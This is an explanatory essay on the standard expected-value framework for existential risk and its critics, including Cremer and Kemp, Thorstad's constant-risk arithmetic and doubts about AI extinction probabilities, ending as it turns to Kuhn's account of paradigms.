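# Reasoning about catastrophic risk when the standard framework is in dispute

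## What is the standard way of reasoning about existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual candidates include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists warned of particular dangers through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but the study of all these dangers together is recent. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace it to a group of transhumanists at the start of this century, who hoped that technology would transform the human condition and feared that uncontrolled AI might destroy humanity first. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the papers that gave the field its vocabulary. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, introduced the ideas to general readers in 2020.

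The standard way of reasoning about existential risk has three layers. A definition, based on a set of values, specifies what counts as the catastrophe. An assessment assigns it a probability. A decision rule then combines the two to determine what people should do. Someone can accept one layer and reject another. For example, they may agree that extinction would be the worst possible outcome but doubt that anyone can put a probability on it, or they may accept the probabilities but deny that these should determine what people do.

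### What counts as the catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local group or all of humankind. Intensity is whether the harm is "endurable", meaning that people can recover from it or find ways to cope, or "terminal", meaning that it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

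Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition so that an existential risk is one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because humanity cannot outlast the physical conditions for life. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves remarks in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of possible definitions, an extinction that came only when thermodynamics made it unavoidable would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. The word "desirable" makes a value judgement explicit. Neither version mentions *Homo sapiens*, so it would not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into another species with the qualities worth caring about.

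In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and an inescapable dystopia.

"Potential" has a particular content for Bostrom. He measures it against technological maturity, by which he means capabilities that give close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. His 2013 paper lists four ways to fail:

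- humanity dies out before reaching maturity;
- it survives but never gets there;
- it gets there in a form that is badly and irreparably flawed;
- it gets there in good order and later ruins its prospects.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) points out that, under the second item of this definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress.

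A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not recovery is possible. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would meet that threshold without being existential. Bostrom's examples of endurable global disasters include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, though he adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Conversely, permanent stagnation would be existential but might kill nobody, so it could fall below the threshold. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, most scholars in the field have since moved towards the broader category of global catastrophic risk.

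Bostrom makes permanence the threshold, even though a disaster that killed most people alive would be worse than anything in history. His reason comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second destroys all the history that might have followed.

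Whether Parfit is right depends on how one values people who do not yet exist. Total utilitarianism supports him most strongly. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives, so a life in the year 1,000,000 counts as much as a life today. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, and its strong form holds that they matter most in the most important choices. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in going beyond the present human form, towards much longer lives, greater intelligence and a larger capacity for well-being. Bostrom's definition draws directly on transhumanism, and he writes that permanently preventing such a transformation may itself be an existential catastrophe.

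He thinks non-utilitarians also have reason to prevent human extinction, for example if they see human history as a shared project or feel a duty to hand on what earlier generations built. But he grants that the degree of priority may vary greatly between moral theories, which is a large concession. Greaves notes that the enormous badness of extinction follows quite naturally if one adds up the welfare of all who ever live, and much less clearly on "person-affecting" views, which roughly count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody.

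### How likely it is

Probability here means a degree of belief, roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given present evidence. Bostrom (2013) illustrates this with a cave that may or may not hold a hungry lion. If you cannot tell, the cave is unsafe for you even if it turns out to be empty. By the same reasoning, he counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, because some people at the time feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and did not yet know that this was physically impossible.

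The evidence on extinction risk from natural hazards is fairly good. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction from natural hazards had been 1 in 100 per century, the odds of surviving all 2,000 would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk is very probably far lower. Bostrom cautioned in 2002 that only survivors can inspect this record. New technologies have no such record, so researchers rely on scenarios, analogies and expert opinion. One chapter in Beard and Hobson's collection reviews the methods in use and concludes that none of them is perfect.

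Bostrom also argues that a very low risk estimate should rarely be taken at face value, because the chance that the analysis is wrong can add more risk than the estimate itself. Suppose a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such studies contains a fatal error, and the real chance when there is an error is one in a thousand. The possibility of error then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure.

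This approach factors ignorance into the probability. That is hard to do under deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the values.

The best-known output of this layer is Ord's estimate. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he put the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about one in six. The title comes from an older remark by the cosmologist Martin Rees that those are the odds in Russian roulette. Ord built up his estimate risk by risk. The main figures appear in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post by a writer who signs as MichaelA, and in Ord's 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

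| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human values ("unaligned" AI) | 1 in 10 |
| Pandemics, chiefly engineered ones | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks (dystopia, nanotechnology and so on) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
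| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total, while nuclear war and climate change add little. The total covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, but headlines tend to mention only extinction. One example is the 2023 article *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, which questions the number and describes its influence on public debate.

Ord's estimates, including the one in six, are the considered judgements of one well-informed person, because there are no repeated cases from which to measure a frequency. He asks readers not to take the numbers as "completely objective" and warns that each could easily be three times higher or lower, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. MichaelA, who admires the book, thought even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject and could not tell which kinds of disaster the AI figure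 covered.

Ord's 2024 talk shows how coarse his estimates are. Since he had finished the book, Russia had invaded Ukraine, a pandemic had swept the world, and language models had replaced game-playing systems at the front of AI research. Ord judged that climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk had gone up, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had "moved that far". Such estimates can place the risk from AI a hundred times above the risk from nuclear war, but they are too coarse to show how the war in Ukraine changed the nuclear risk.

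### What to do

The standard argument uses the decision rule of maximising expected value, though other rules exist. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Suppose a health ministry can fund either a programme that will certainly save 100 lives or one that has a 1 in 5 chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The first has an expected value of 100 lives, and the second has an expected value of 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 200 lives. A ministry that follows the rule picks the second, although it will probably save no one.

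Bostrom's 2013 paper applies expected value reasoning to the whole human future. His first, cautious estimate counts only people on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it can hold 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. A project that lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then has an expected value of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives. This makes a reduction in risk too small for anyone to detect worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

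The stakes are higher if humanity settles space. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could hold at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience if most future minds run on computers. The larger figure corresponds to about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He then gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would therefore save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰, so he seems to have understated it by a factor of ten billion. The stakes are so large that even an error of this size doesn't change his conclusion.

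By the same arithmetic, settling space quickly matters less than avoiding existential catastrophe. In a passage quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. If the future lasts for billions of years, a ten-million-year delay takes up less than 1% of it.

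He draws a rule of thumb called maxipok from these sums. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as an aid to setting priorities for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and acknowledges that there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. No option removes every chance of extinction, so the worst case is always much the same, and under maximin we should all just enjoy ourselves now rather than try to reduce the risk.

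Bostrom also writes that one might argue, on this basis, that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than the certain rescue of a billion people. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain good. Bostrom does not think the danger itself is tiny. In his 2002 paper he called any estimate below 25% misguided, though he set no time limit, and in the later one he reports that people who had looked into the question typically estimated 10–20% for this century. But a single project may reduce the risk by only a tiny amount, and the case for funding it then rests almost entirely on the size of the future.

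### Why it caught on

The framework gave people a common measure, the probability of existential catastrophe within a century. With it, they could compare an astronomer's impact rates, a virologist's worries about laboratory leaks and a programmer's worries about a machine's goals, which have no natural unit in common. Readers immediately put it to use. MichaelA noticed that Ord rated the "other" human-made risks about twenty times higher than nuclear war, and asked whether people should shift their careers and donations to match. MichaelA also noted that the estimates cover the size of a risk, not how easily anyone could reduce it.

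It also explained why sensible institutions might overlook the largest dangers. Bostrom argued in 2002 that societies learn to handle fires and epidemics by trial and error, which cannot work for extinction because no one would survive to learn from it. Safety from extinction is also a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so markets will tend to provide too little of it. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk, though such comparisons depend a little on the search term. *Endgame Philosophy* reports that a 2020 search of a database of academic papers found 100 on "human extinction" and 2,103 on "dung beetles", but also 7,166 on "genocide", which suggests that scholars had neglected extinction as such but not mass death.

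Money and attention followed, much of it through effective altruism, a movement that Ord helped to start and whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. By December 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy alone had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, by Cremer and Kemp's count. In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI with existential risk on the agenda, and 28 countries and the European Union signed its declaration. Cremer and Kemp, who named the framework the "techno-utopian approach" in their critique of it, say it played an important part in establishing the field. In 2021 they also wrote that the field still appeared to have no coherent alternative.

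## What is said to be wrong with it?

Critics have challenged every part of the framework, though usually one part at a time. Cremer and Kemp object mainly to the definition and the values behind it. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the values for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Much of the debate over these criticisms has been in online forums, where replies are quick and often sharp but rarely worked out in full.

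### Values and definitions

Cremer and Kemp worked in the field they criticised. In 2021 she was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and he was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their first complaint is that the framework rests on values few people hold. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a small part of that family. As for transhumanism, a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men and that the median age was in the early thirties.

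These figures show who joined an association, not how many people would accept its ideas if asked, and the critics acknowledge that nobody has asked the wider population. They also concede that an unpopular view may be true. But they argue that it is imprudent to let one small group's moral theory settle decisions about extinction, because nobody knows which theory is correct and the decisions affect everyone.

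Cremer and Kemp agree with Bostrom that people who reject utilitarianism also have reasons to prevent extinction, but they deny that those reasons lead to strong longtermism. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. Someone with her view would work hard to prevent a nuclear war, but would not count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives as a reason to do so.

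Cremer and Kemp next object to the word "potential", whose content Ord leaves open. He proposes that humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level, which he calls existential security, and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot tell whether we have reached security until we know what would count as losing our potential. They accept that almost everyone would reject some futures, such as a nuclear winter. But the definition also covers permanent dystopias and unrecovered collapse, about which people disagree much more. It also doesn't specify how much potential humanity must lose, how permanent the loss must be, or how likely it must be before the danger counts as existential. Two analysts with the same evidence could therefore classify the same danger differently without either making a mistake.

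Cremer and Kemp illustrate this with a permanent return to life without agriculture. The standard texts count it as an existential catastrophe, but they think someone who values virtue, freedom or equality might not. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they presented the paper, answered that a future in which nearly half of all children died would be abhorrent. That is a good reply to the example, but it depends on the kind of argument about values that Cremer and Kemp say the definition conceals. They recommend separating the study of how people might die out from the study of which futures are worth having.

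### Hazards, inevitability and dangerous cures

The standard texts tend to take hazards one by one and ask whether each could end humanity. Cremer and Kemp think this misses how disasters develop. One of their examples is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying alone does not look like a threat to civilisation, but if a war or a solar flare disabled the equipment for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly. A list of separate hazards would leave out this combined danger. Researchers on natural disasters therefore treat the hazard as only one component of risk, alongside people's exposure and vulnerability to it.

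Cremer and Kemp also think this method favours speculation. Decades of data limit what anyone can claim about climate change, but nobody can rule out a scenario in which a future machine kills everyone. They write that a field that searches for a single lethal hazard "will end up writing science fiction". They published this in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, so anyone making the same criticism about AI today would have to address much more evidence about how such systems behave.

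Critics also accuse the framework of technological determinism, the assumption that people can do little to change the course of technology. Bostrom has conjectured that, unless technological development stops altogether, humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Cremer and Kemp reply with a case of restraint. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon over Vietnam to disrupt enemy supplies, a 1976 treaty against the military use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. A single treaty is weak evidence, because states find it easier to give up a weapon of doubtful value than one that would win wars. But the assumption affects policy advice. Ord ranked AI as the largest risk and recommended research on making it safe, rather than delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp note that scholars of existential risk are often more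 willing to halt dangerous work in biology, and they have not seen a convincing reason for the difference.

Cremer and Kemp's last major objection concerns response risk, the harm caused by measures taken against a risk. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to increase secrecy in ways that weakened democratic control of the military. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the size and severity of the disaster. They fear that the threat of extinction could justify much worse measures. Bostrom, in a paper on technologies that might devastate civilisation by default, discusses worldwide surveillance in which every citizen wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. He presents it as a possible answer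 to a hypothetical danger, but the paper also includes a box of policy implications.

Cremer and Kemp argue that if permanently failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, as the framework defines it, then giving up dangerous technology for good cannot count as safety, and surveillance may seem to be the only option left. The definition counts against a permanent halt, but not against a long pause. Bostrom would accept a ten-million-year delay in settling space to cut the risk by one percentage point, so by his values a century's moratorium on a dangerous technology would be a very small sacrifice if it worked. Someone who shares those values and still dismisses moratoria must therefore believe that moratoria do not work, and historians and political scientists can test that belief. Cremer and Kemp's own safeguard is democratic control over which risks to take.

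### Did the paper attempt too much?

The authors opened the forum discussion by describing how hard it had been to publish the paper. They wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop it for fear of offending donors. Several people who made funding decisions replied that such criticism would not count against anyone.

The most substantial objection came from a commenter, Rubi, who thought the paper was poorly argued because it tried to do too much at once. In Rubi's view, it often said there was a case against the framework, added a citation or two, and ignored how defenders would respond. Rubi's main example was differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had written that it was "unclear why" this would be more feasible or effective than bans. Rubi asked how more than twenty reviewers, about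 half of them chosen as likely sceptics, could have failed to give them a reason.

A ban works only if nearly everyone who could build the technology complies, and a state that gives up a useful weapon must trust its rivals to do the same. A better vaccine needs no such agreement, since one government or foundation can pay for it and many other countries can benefit. Cremer and Kemp raise two problems with slowing some technologies and speeding up others. Nobody can reliably predict years in advance which unbuilt technologies will prove dangerous, and because technologies are linked, adjusting their speeds worldwide would take a finely tuned set of regulations. The second problem is serious for slowing technologies down, which needs much the same cooperation as a ban, but it matters far less for speeding up a vaccine.

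The authors answered that they had set out to list unanswered questions, much as a research agenda does, not to refute the framework or defend a position on every question. They said a critique of a whole framework had to be broad. They accepted that arguments for differential development exist, but said that too little peer-reviewed evidence supported it as a cornerstone of policy. They added that nobody expected the texts they were criticising to answer every possible counterargument. Rubi replied that pointing out unanswered questions and false assumptions is how one argues against something, and that the request had been for answers to *any* of the counterarguments, especially the obvious ones.

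Rubi is right about the example, because a writer who calls something unclear should address the best-known attempt to clarify it. But the complaint doesn't answer the objections to "potential", which don't depend on whether bans work better than vaccines.

### Thorstad's arithmetic

Humanity would have to survive another ten million centuries to reach Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad asks how the calculation changes if the danger persists.

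He adopts a simple model that Ord had used. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving one century is then 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

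With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks alone. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures the present century, worth *v*, and the chance of a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*. The value of the project is therefore

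*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk has cancelled out. Suppose *f* is 10%. If the risk is 20%, the project removes two percentage points of it and survival is worth 5*v*, so the project is worth 0.1*v*. If the risk is 2%, the project removes only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the project is again worth 0.1*v*. When the risk is higher, the project removes more of it, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter. Even a project that eliminated this century's risk would be worth only as much as one extra century.

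In Bostrom's example, each century holds 10⁹ lives and cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁸ lives. If humanity faces a constant risk of 20% per century, the same cut is worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹ = 50 lives.

In this model, a higher estimate of risk does not change the value of a proportional cut, and it lowers the value of a cut of a fixed size. Cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05*v*, compared with 0.5*v* for the same cut to a 2% risk. This is odd because people usually cite high estimates of risk as a reason to make reducing it a priority. The title of a 2023 press notice from Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, captures the oddity.

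Thorstad then changes the assumptions in the pessimists' favour. He supposes that future centuries are worth more than ours because they hold more people or happier ones, or that a project reduces the risk in every future century. The table uses his formulas to value a 10% cut in the risk.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century has equal value | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
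| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Value grows with the cube of time | 60.5*v* | about 75 million *v* |
| Equal value, but the project cuts the risk in every century | 0.56*v* | 56*v* |

Growth strengthens the standard argument, but far more for people who think the risk is low. If the risk is 20% per century, the value stays far below the enormous figures the argument needs.

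### The time of perils

One change that does rescue the standard argument is to assume that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that a young technological civilisation either learns to control its powers or destroys itself.

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, the expected value of the future after surviving this century is 10,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by 10% raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 10,000*v* = 200*v*. That is 2,000 times its value under constant risk. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ is then worth 100,000 lives instead of 50. This is still only a thousandth of his figure, because a risk of 0.01% per century adds up over a billion years.

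The result depends heavily on how soon safety arrives and how much risk remains afterwards. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the same 10% cut is worth 160*v*, because humanity also has to get through the second. If it lasts ten centuries, the value falls to about 27*v*, and with fifty it is back to 0.1*v*. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the cut is worth 16*v*. (The text of Thorstad's preprint gives 160*v*, but his formula and table both give 16*v*.) Thorstad compares two patients who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

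Thorstad then examines three reasons for expecting safety to come soon. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a person does when growing up. Thorstad replies that the hypothesis requires a much larger change than this could bring. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so even if one of them came to care about everyone on Earth, it would care about at most twenty times as many people as it does now.

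Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people who grow rich gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad points out that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas most pessimists blame technology. Work on safety can also create new dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. And Aschenbrenner assumes that societies spend their resources in the best way, although each country would rather let others pay for safety.

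The third reason is space settlement. People on several planets would be safer from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

He leaves out what may be the most important reason to expect the dangerous period to end. He acknowledges in a footnote that advanced AI might end it, for example by putting one body in control of all the other risks, but says the question is too large for the paper. This is a serious gap because many defenders of the standard view expect safety to come from AI.

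### How defenders have answered

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether any leading organisation or longtermist had answered Thorstad. The economist Philip Trammell replied that every important argument in Thorstad's papers had been refuted before Thorstad wrote it. But the example Trammell worked through concerned a different paper. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill had argued that a gift towards asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as a gift to the best global health charity does in the short term. That may well be true, and Thorstad accepts that asteroid monitoring is a strong case, but it does not establish whether the risk from AI or engineered pandemics will fall to 0.01% a century. Another participant concluded that no major reply had appeared since Thorstad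 wrote.

The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* criticizes the assumption of constant risk. It distinguishes dangers that recur for as long as we are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers we face once. If superintelligent AI is possible, humanity may have to survive its arrival only once, and if it is impossible, the danger does not exist. Treating it as a new threat every century therefore exaggerates the chance that it eventually kills us.

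Uncertainty about the extinction rate also makes the expected future longer. A well-known review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true figure is at least ten times lower. If we consider 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%. Over a long enough period, nearly all of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right.

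The most damaging reply accepts Thorstad's formulas. He calls the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive", but someone who maximises expected value needs only a probability, not a conclusive argument. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk will drop to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%. A 10% cut is then worth 0.01 × 200*v* + 0.99 × 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*. That is 21 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure our long-term survival. The author offers this as a subjective judgement and, when a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, could say only that 0.5% felt too low.

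Another forum reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, estimates that the correction makes risk reduction about 100 times less valuable and argues that this hardly matters. If Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future people has even a 0.01% chance of being right, reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ still creates 10²⁸ lives in expectation. But this is a clear case of fanaticism, which many people see as a reason to distrust the rule.

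Thorstad has responded that strong and surprising claims need substantial evidence before they deserve a probability large enough to matter. In a podcast quoted in the thread Mathers began, Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeros". Longtermists often claim that their projects are better than the alternatives by ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, so they can concede several to any single objection and still come out ahead. He doubts the advantage would survive all the objections together. If uncertainty about future population removes eight zeros and uncertainty about the time of perils removes nine, the advantage is gone.

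Seventeen zeros would be enough, but he has not shown that they should concede so many. Conceding nine of them on the time of perils means putting the chance of lasting safety at around one in a billion, and *High risk, low reward* gives no argument for a number that low. His critics have mostly asserted their 1% or 10% rather than defended it. Carl Shulman has come closest to making a positive case, in an often-cited comment. He lists ways a rich and advanced civilisation might become secure, such as cheap detection of pathogens and friendly AI that enforces treaties for billions of years, and he thinks this outcome is more likely than not if humanity survives the next few centuries.

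Two difficulties remain for defenders even if Shulman is right. Someone who doubts that anyone can make advanced AI safe should also be less confident that safe AI will end the time of perils. A commenter in Mathers' thread asked why such people do not give to malaria charities instead. Vasco Grilo, another participant, pointed out that an action may only delay a disaster. If a safeguard prevents extinction in 2025 and the same danger kills everyone in 2026, the safeguard has added one year, but the standard calculation counts the whole future as its benefit.

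The model can be improved without settling any of this. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends it to risks that rise and fall in more complicated ways, and to projects whose effects last for different lengths of time.

### Can anyone know the probabilities?

Thorstad set the risk at 20% only to have a definite number. That figure is close to published estimates, including Ord's one in six and a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. His formulas work with any figure, so we cannot use them to judge whether 20% is meaningful.

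In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has a trustworthy basis for estimating these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash because it has records of many similar drivers. Those drivers form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to learn from. AI existential risk has no such class, because nobody has records of how other species fared with the machines they built.

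Sometimes a tested model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a human civilisation, but astronomers know how objects move and roughly how often asteroids of each size strike the Earth, so they can calculate the chance of a large impact. Researchers have no tested model connecting advances in AI to human extinction.

That leaves the judgement of forecasters. We trust a weather forecaster because we can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days when she said there was a 30% chance of rain. Forecasters of extinction cannot build such a track record. If one person gives a probability of 1% and another gives 0.01%, a century of survival would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to check. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event without precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments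 should not base policy on these estimates, though they do not conclude that the risk is zero.

The most careful attempt to produce such numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams where the two groups tried to persuade each other. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. They could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so they instead rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

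The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. The two groups' forecasts converged little over months of discussion, even with money at stake. Ord's figures cover more than extinction, so none of these is directly comparable with them, but both groups put the risk of extinction from AI well below his 10%.

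In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts for some of the tournament's shorter-range questions, whose answers were by then known. Overall, it found no clear difference in accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

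This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Equal scores on the short questions give us no reason to prefer the median of 3% to the median of 0.38%, even though they differ by a factor of eight. The mistakes about AI do not settle which is more accurate either. They suggest that participants expected powerful systems too late, but a forecaster can be wrong about when a machine will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right about whether it will kill anyone. The tournament did measure well how much informed people disagree, which a single published estimate does not show.

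Defenders of the estimates reply that a decision about a risk implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a government declines to spend £1 billion on a safeguard that would prevent £20 billion of damage if a particular disaster occurred. It has acted as though the chance of the disaster were below 5%. Others can challenge that assumption only if the government states it, even as a rough estimate. When a risk has no number, people tend in practice to treat it as zero.

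This is a good argument against treating silence as neutral, but we can infer the 5% only if we assume that the government maximises expected value. It might instead have refused because voters would not accept the safeguard, or because it gives priority to harms it can demonstrate. Even if every choice does imply that a probability lies above or below some threshold, it doesn't follow that anyone knows the probability well enough to say which. The reply shows that decisions have implications for probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is that we have no reliable way to check those implications.

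### Correcting the framework or rejecting it

Thorstad says he wants to meet pessimists on their "own turf". He keeps expected value and lets them add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. If he is right, they have made a mistake by their own standards, which they can correct by using a lower value for the future or by defending the time of perils hypothesis. Neither correction requires a new definition or a new rule for choosing. Muñoz Morán's more realistic risk paths and tournaments that try to elicit better estimates don't require them either.

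Cremer and Kemp's paper contains criticisms of both kinds. A follower of Bostrom could accept their advice to study how hazards combine, or to count the harm done by emergency powers, and include the results in the calculation. Anyone who wants the best expected outcome should already be counting such response risk. But making the calculation more accurate would not answer their objection to letting a small group's values decide what counts as a catastrophe. They call for "revising or abandoning" the approach, two options that would take very different amounts of work.

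Narayanan and Kapoor can accept Bostrom's values and agree that extinction would be terrible. But if they are right, a government that tries to apply his rule to AI has no usable probability to multiply by, and a better estimate of *v* will not help. The government has to decide in some other way, and a critic who doesn't propose one can expect to be asked for it.

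## Must someone who rejects a framework offer another?

Critics of the standard approach to existential risk are often told that they must propose a better one before anyone should abandon it. Philosophers of science argued over this demand in the 1960s, before existential risk was a field, while trying to explain why scientists keep using theories that have failed a test. Economists and lawyers later turned it into a proverb.

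### Why scientists keep theories that fail

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the argument in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He thought that sciences grow steadily for long periods, with occasional interruptions by revolutions. In the steady periods, everyone in a field works within one paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions that they use to judge which problems are worth attempting.

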